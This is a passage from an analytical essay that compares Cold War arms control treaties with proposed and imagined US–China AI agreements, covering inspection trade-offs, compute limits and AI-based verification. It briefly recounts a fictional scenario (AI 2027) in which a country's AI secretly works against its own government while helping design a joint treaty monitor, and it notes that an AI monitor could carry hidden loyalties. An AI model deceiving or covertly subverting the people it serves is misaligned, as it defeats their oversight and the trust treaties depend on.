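| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
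| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unclear | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| SALT I, 1972 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Presidential initiatives, 1991 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
| New START, 2010 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
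| US–China AI commitments, 2024–26 | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Not needed | None public |
| **Imagined agreements** | | | | | | | |
| *Peace Through Prophecy*, 2040 | Yes | Assumed | No | Skipped | Yes | Assumed | Yes |
| *To Light*, by 2045 | Yes | Partly | No | Skipped | Yes | Assumed | Yes |
| *Core Central*, by 2043 | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Assumed | Partly |
| *AI 2027*, July 2028 | No | A year late | No | No | AIs instead | Assumed | Yes |
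| *AI 2040: Plan A*, 2029 | No | Planned | Partly | No | Partly | Assumed | Partly |

### Necessary, helpful or merely present

All three failed proposals followed a crisis or a war, but only two of the eight agreements from 1963 to 2010 did. Frightened governments make more ambitious proposals, which fail more often, so this difference doesn't mean that crises prevent agreements.

Crises sometimes helped arms control agreements form, but they were not necessary and sometimes got in the way. The Berlin crisis of 1961 ended the halt in nuclear testing when it might have made it permanent. The loss of an American spy plane wrecked the Paris summit of 1960, and the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the SALT talks by more than a year. The Cuban missile crisis did help, but the governments already had a finished draft to turn to. The Outer Space Treaty, SALT I and New START came about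 without any crisis.

Parity seems close to necessary when an agreement limits the weapons that decide who is ahead, but irrelevant to some other kinds of agreement. The Soviet Union was behind in 1963 and still signed a test ban, because the ban let it keep catching up. A missile freeze in 1964 would have fixed it in second place, and the Soviet Union accepted a limit on launchers only in 1972, when it had drawn level. Even then, the two forces don't have to match, since each side may accept a limit to stop something the other does better. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that governments negotiate for advantage as well as for disarmament and stability, and that the Nixon administration pursued several of these aims at once in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty.

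Every agreement in the table after 1963 built on an earlier one. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, found the same pattern in attempts at arms control from ancient times onwards. They think, for example, that the 1997 ban on landmines made the 2008 ban on cluster munitions easier. It's hard to say how far earlier agreements caused later ones, since rivals who get on well enough to sign one are more likely to sign another. New START is the best evidence that earlier agreements help, because its negotiators reused rules and procedures that already worked. When the superpowers negotiated the 1963 test ban, they had little to build on beyond a broken moratorium, a new hotline and the Antarctic Treaty of 1959. Coe and Vaynman, in the appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that the Soviet Union accepted inspections in Antarctica, where they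 posed no threat to its military secrets.

Domestic approval looks necessary, though partly by definition, because governments seldom sign agreements they expect their own side to reject. SALT II is the exception in the nuclear record. Wolfsthal (2020) reported that some American analysts saw no future for arms treaties that need the Senate's consent. Political commitments don't need that consent, and their lack of legal force may matter less than lawyers would expect. Scharre and Lamberth found that an agreement's legal status has had little or no bearing on its success. States used gas in the First World War despite a treaty, while an informal group of countries has restricted exports of materials for chemical and biological weapons since 1985.

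New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* summarises a 2026 book which argues that uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics, for example during a change of leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible. Gorbachev's rise and the failed Moscow coup of 1991 both fit this argument.

The two conditions that best separate the agreements from the failed proposals concern checking compliance. None of the failed proposals had checks that both sides would accept. Six of the eight agreements had them at least in part. In the other two, the biological weapons agreement and the 1991 initiatives, the United States was giving up weapons it no longer wanted. When the available checks fell short, negotiators usually narrowed the agreement, leaving out underground tests in 1963 and warheads in 1972.

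### Why rivals refuse inspectors

Arming is expensive, so two rivals could both gain by agreeing to do less of it. Such agreements are rare, and the usual explanation is that each side expects the other to cheat. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this explanation incomplete, because a government can show that it isn't cheating by letting inspectors in. They ask why governments so often refuse inspections.

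One explanation for why arms control agreements are hard to reach is that inspectors see too much. An inspector who confirms that a base has no forbidden missiles also learns where its fuel, radar and weak points are. An inspection system therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but little enough that the inspecting state would rather keep the agreement than use what it has learned in a war or an arms race.

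Let *p* be the chance that monitoring detects a violation. Let *p*-min be the lowest value that deters cheating, and *p*-max the highest value at which the inspecting state still prefers the deal. If satellites and spies alone can reach *p*-min, the two sides can make a deal without inspectors. If they can't, a deal is possible if and only if

*p*-min ≤ *p*-max.

Coe and Vaynman derive this from a game with many periods, but a single round with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose a state gains 30 if it cheats undetected and loses 20 if inspectors catch it. If *p* is the probability that inspectors catch a cheating state, the state expects no net gain from cheating when 20*p* is at least 30(1 − *p*), or when *p* is at least 60%.

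Suppose the inspecting state values the deal at 50. Without inside knowledge, it would get 35 from breaking the deal. Inspections raise this to 35 + 20*p*, where *p* is the share of violations they catch. The state keeps the deal as long as 35 + 20*p* is no more than 50, so *p* can be at most 75%. Any system that catches between 60% and 75% of violations would satisfy both sides.

If the same weapons are kept on bases with many other secrets, inspections might be worth 30*p* to an attacker. The upper limit on *p* then falls to 50%, below the 60% needed to deter cheating, so no inspection system can work.

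A deal could become possible again in two ways. Better satellites might raise detection to 60% without anybody entering the country, just as satellites could monitor missile silos before SALT I. Or the two sides could limit something less important. If undetected cheating gained only 10, monitoring would need to catch just one violation in three.

Coe and Vaynman's model implies that some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying. This suggests that negotiators should worry less about whether a rival is trustworthy and more about what else inspections might reveal.

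### The evidence for the trade-off

The clearest of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid its weapons work also guarded Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted access to the palaces where he lived. He had reason to fear the inspections, since the United States was trying to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

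Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspectors, because a battleship takes years to build and spies could easily see one under construction. They failed to limit aircraft or armies, which would have needed inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown how weak its forces were. One minister worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", which might have led France to doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

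A proposed missile freeze failed in 1964, when American officials thought verifying it would require inspectors. SALT I succeeded once satellites could do most of the monitoring. The INF negotiators made inspections less intrusive. They dropped the American demand to inspect almost anywhere, and designed a sensor for one factory gate that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones.

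These three sets of arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the theory covers important cases. But they don't prove that the trade-off was decisive. The Soviet Union had another good reason to reject the freeze in 1964: it was behind, as Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in their appendix. In the INF talks, Soviet leaders decided that their generals had exaggerated the danger of inspections and were mostly protecting bureaucratic incompetence. That judgement came from a new leader who already wanted better relations with the West, so the trade-off may have looked milder because the politics had changed.

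Coe and Vaynman's theory also assumes that both governments would be better off with a deal, so it can predict which deals would survive but not when governments will want one. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be seriously open to a deal before anyone can solve the problem of enforcing it. That openness was missing for almost 18 years after Hiroshima, when the superpowers held no serious talks on a non-proliferation treaty.

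### Experts and learning

Experts and institutions were in place before all eight agreements, so they may well be necessary for an agreement. They are not enough, because the talks on a full test ban failed even though both were in place.

*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) describes how an "epistemic community" contributed to the ABM Treaty. An epistemic community is a network of specialists who share a policy goal and beliefs about cause and effect, and whom governments treat as authorities. American scientists and strategists developed theories about a kind of war that nobody had fought. Jerome Wiesner, who had directed the staff of a government study on nuclear attack, concluded from it that no defence could really protect the American people. The US government based its negotiating position on the experts' ideas, which also spread to the Soviet Union. By 1972 both governments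 were willing to sign a treaty that left their own cities open to attack.

Governments must understand a danger in similar ways before they can see a shared interest in limiting it. Adler's account covers this condition, which the theory of inspections leaves out. It is harder to show that the experts caused the treaty, because the Soviet Union also had practical reasons to stop an American defence system it might not be able to match. Adler adds that the American experts were several factions, held together partly by common opponents, so such a group doesn't need to agree on everything.

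In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, Nye (1987) examines what the two rivals learned about five subjects: the destructive power of nuclear weapons, the problem of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race, and the structure of each side's forces. The two countries learned to different degrees in each. Learning helped produce agreements and rules on particular subjects, which in turn led to more learning.

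Some of this learning happened without talks. The US Air Force decided it might be safe to keep missiles on trains in garrisons after watching the Soviet Union do so. Learning was also uneven within each country. In 1965 one Soviet general called it a dangerous illusion to think nuclear war could still serve political ends, while a lieutenant colonel warned that rejecting the possibility of victory was harmful.

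For AI, the two governments would need to learn that they could lose control of the technology, and each would need to know that the other believed it. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a simple model in which two countries choose between a normal and a faster pace. Both tend to speed up when being first is worth more than the perceived risk. When the risk looks larger, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. The paper concludes that the incentives will favour racing until the countries can use common knowledge of the dangers to coordinate.

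The model assumes that both countries have the same information and see the same risks. Real governments would first have to reach that shared understanding, and Nye's account suggests that this can take decades and happen faster on some subjects than others.

### What the imagined treaties supply, assume and skip

All five imagined agreements in the table follow a crisis or an alarming discovery, which is exciting to write about, but most real agreements did not. The stories include much less about earlier agreements. Only *Core Central* has anything like a first step, the safety rules that countries adopt before joining the shared AI system.

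The worldbuilding contest's rules required a balance of power, so entrants could take parity as given. They mostly assumed domestic approval of the agreements. *Peace Through Prophecy* is stronger than the other entries on institutions, because its governments spend 14 years improving how they make decisions. But it doesn't explain why either superpower would admit inspectors to its most secret laboratories.

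*AI 2027* avoids the trade-off by handing the monitoring to Consensus-1, the AI the two sides design together. Coe and Vaynman suggest a similar remedy, a third party that has full access to both countries but reports only whether they are complying. They warn that it works only if both sides trust it, and that a rival might penetrate it. *AI 2027* depicts an extreme case of such penetration, in which China's own AI helps design the monitor while secretly working against the Chinese government.

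*AI 2040: Plan A* addresses more of the conditions than any other story. Its requirement to publish AI research could ease the trade-off, since inspectors can't steal secrets that companies have already published. But data centres would still hold other secrets, including finished models and perhaps military work. The plan also puts each country's data centres within the other's reach. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this increases what each side can gain by breaking the deal, and the plan relies on the threat of mutual destruction to offset that gain.

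Plan A also omits earlier agreements. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 might count as a first step if they eventually staff it.

### Too few cases, and the wrong ones

McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, reports that some people find comparisons with nuclear arms control important for understanding competition over AI, while others call them an irrelevant distraction. The sceptics have several good arguments.

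Eight agreements and three failures are a small sample, and the same two countries negotiated nearly all of them. The failures in the table are also famous and well documented, while proposals that an official considered briefly and dropped go unrecorded. If many of those proposals also had experts, earlier agreements and acceptable checks behind them, these conditions matter less than they seem to.

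Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, partly answer this by studying every technology that modern states have used as a weapon or weapon platform, whether or not anyone had agreed to limit it. They count 24, and for each they ask whether an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it.

When a technology's civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors need to look more closely. If the technology is also in use everywhere, inspection becomes more dangerous because inspectors see so much else. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone". Governments failed to reach agreements on almost everything in it, including drones and cyber weapons. Nuclear technology is outside the dead zone because it has only the first problem. A reactor may be hard to tell from part of a weapons programme,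 but an inspector who visits one learns little about the rest of the military.

AI seems to belong in the dead zone, since the same model can serve a bank and an air force, and both want it for many purposes. This weakens the nuclear comparison more than the small number of cases does. Chips may belong there too. Vaynman and Volpe exclude components such as microprocessors from their data, and say that most of the items they excluded would fall in the dead zone and have no agreements limiting them. They add that governments had little to gain from limiting these items, so the absence of agreements may not prove much.

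A treaty that restricts both military and civilian uses of a technology doesn't need to tell them apart. Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that the great powers could have made armies much easier to monitor in the 1920s by banning all motor vehicles. The cost to their economies would have been absurd. A halt to all large AI training works the same way. Inspectors wouldn't need to know what a model was for, but everyone would lose the medicines and other benefits the training might have brought. Governments would accept this only if they were very worried.

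### A general technology in private hands

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, National Institute for Public Policy, 2026) makes the strongest case against the comparison. Dodge and Hochberg think it is a category error to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count, because the same model can write a legal brief, write a phishing campaign and help design a protein, and an inspector would see no change. They expect China to cheat on any treaty while America obeys it, and would rather deny China chips, tools and talent for as long as possible. They disclose that Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of the section on AI as a general technology.

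Scharre and Lamberth agree with part of this. "No AI" lacks the clarity of "no gas", and promising to do without AI would be like promising to do without industry in the late 19th century. But governments did try to restrict particular industrial weapons, with some success. Limits on submarines and bombers failed because they allowed some uses and forbade others, a distinction that collapsed in wartime, not because the weapons were hard to define. A narrow AI agreement, such as one on nuclear launch decisions, is therefore easier to define than a general one, though it may be just as hard to check.

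Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also weakens their case. If a few companies and countries control the advanced chips so tightly that America can deny them to China, the chips should be few enough to track under a treaty. They anticipate this objection and reply that smuggling shows how leaky the controls are. But export controls have to work against a Chinese government that wants the chips. Under a treaty, China would have promised to declare its chips and would risk losing the deal if it hid them. Smuggling shows how hard hidden chips are to find, but not how many a participating government would hide.

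Private ownership makes a difference too. According to an extract in BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, states controlled and funded nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas companies are developing AI and have already spread it around the world. A president could order a government weapons laboratory to stop, but has less direct power over a company. But Coe and Vaynman think that inspections are safer for a government when civilian firms own the sites and have no role in security. That would have been an advantage for an AI agreement a few years ago, but it shrinks as the leading companies do more work for their countries' armed forces.

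### Chips are easier to count than ideas

The draft treaty of November 2025, which would halt dangerous AI development, depends on keeping track of advanced chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is practical because the chips are expensive and specialised, and companies need thousands of them for the most advanced systems.

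The draft limits how many arithmetic operations a company can use to train a model. Training above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, training between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and anything smaller would be unrestricted. The upper limit is strict enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about four times that many operations to train.

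Chips therefore resemble missile silos in one useful way, since inspectors can count them. But a limit on computation, unlike one on missiles or plutonium, weakens as researchers find ways to train better models with less computation. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a dangerous system that now needs 10²⁶ operations would fit under the limit in a little over four years.

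The draft therefore also restricts some research, and checks this partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Checking research is much harder than counting chips, because a new training method can fit in a notebook, and watching researchers closely enough to catch one would reveal a great deal about a country's science. The consultants behind the Baruch Plan gave up on ordinary inspection partly because inspectors would have had to track where scientists worked. An AI treaty that starts with chips could face the same problem a few years later.

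### When there may not be decades

Even if the conditions are the right ones, governments may not have time to meet them. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) think the closest historical parallel is the early Cold War, when adapting to new weapons took decades of work and a great deal of luck. Their OpenAI paper, *AI and International Security*, describes a scenario in which AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, governments would face a century's worth of progress in finding submarines, with institutions built for a much slower pace.

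The nuclear record is less discouraging than its length suggests, because little was happening for much of that time. Scientists from both sides took only one summer, in 1958, to agree on how to detect nuclear tests. Almost 18 of the 23 years between Hiroshima and the Non-Proliferation Treaty passed before the superpowers began serious talks on the treaty. A government that started early could fit much of the useful work into a few years. Scher and colleagues are trying to do some of that work now by drafting an agreement before the political will for it exists.

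But some of the preparation was slow because governments had to build satellites, train inspectors and wait for leaders to change their minds. AI may change while governments prepare to limit it. Scher and colleagues warn that further advances in AI could make their own system less effective.

### Whether AI could speed up a treaty

AI might also help to make the treaty. One important unknown, according to Pruet and colleagues, is what would let AI exceed human skill in strategy and negotiation. They think the answer could lead to better diplomacy, but they also connect it to the possibility that one country gains a decisive advantage. A government might hesitate to use a rival's negotiating system, however skilled, or to trust that its own had no aim besides helping.

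Faster drafting would have made little difference to when the Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed. Of the roughly 275 months between Hiroshima and the signing, joint drafting and the bargaining that followed took about 21. If AI had made that stage ten times faster, governments would have signed about 19 months earlier, still more than 21 years after Hiroshima. For most of the remaining time, governments either hadn't decided they wanted the treaty or wouldn't give up something that stood in its way. AI might have persuaded them sooner, but we can't tell from the nuclear record.

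An AI system would probably help more with the definitions and counting rules of a treaty like START I. It could test thousands of possible rules for loopholes before the next meeting, though each government would still have to decide which loopholes it privately wanted to keep.

AI might help most with verification. The INF factory sensor let inspectors check one narrow question without learning much else, and an AI monitor could do the same with far more complicated information. It could examine everything a data centre was doing and report to the other country only whether the centre was breaking the rules. In the invented example, this would allow more monitoring without giving an attacker anything useful. Both governments would have to be sure that the monitor had no hidden loyalties and that nobody had tampered with it. Their engineers would need to build it together and spend a long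 time trying to break it, starting well before anyone needed the treaty.
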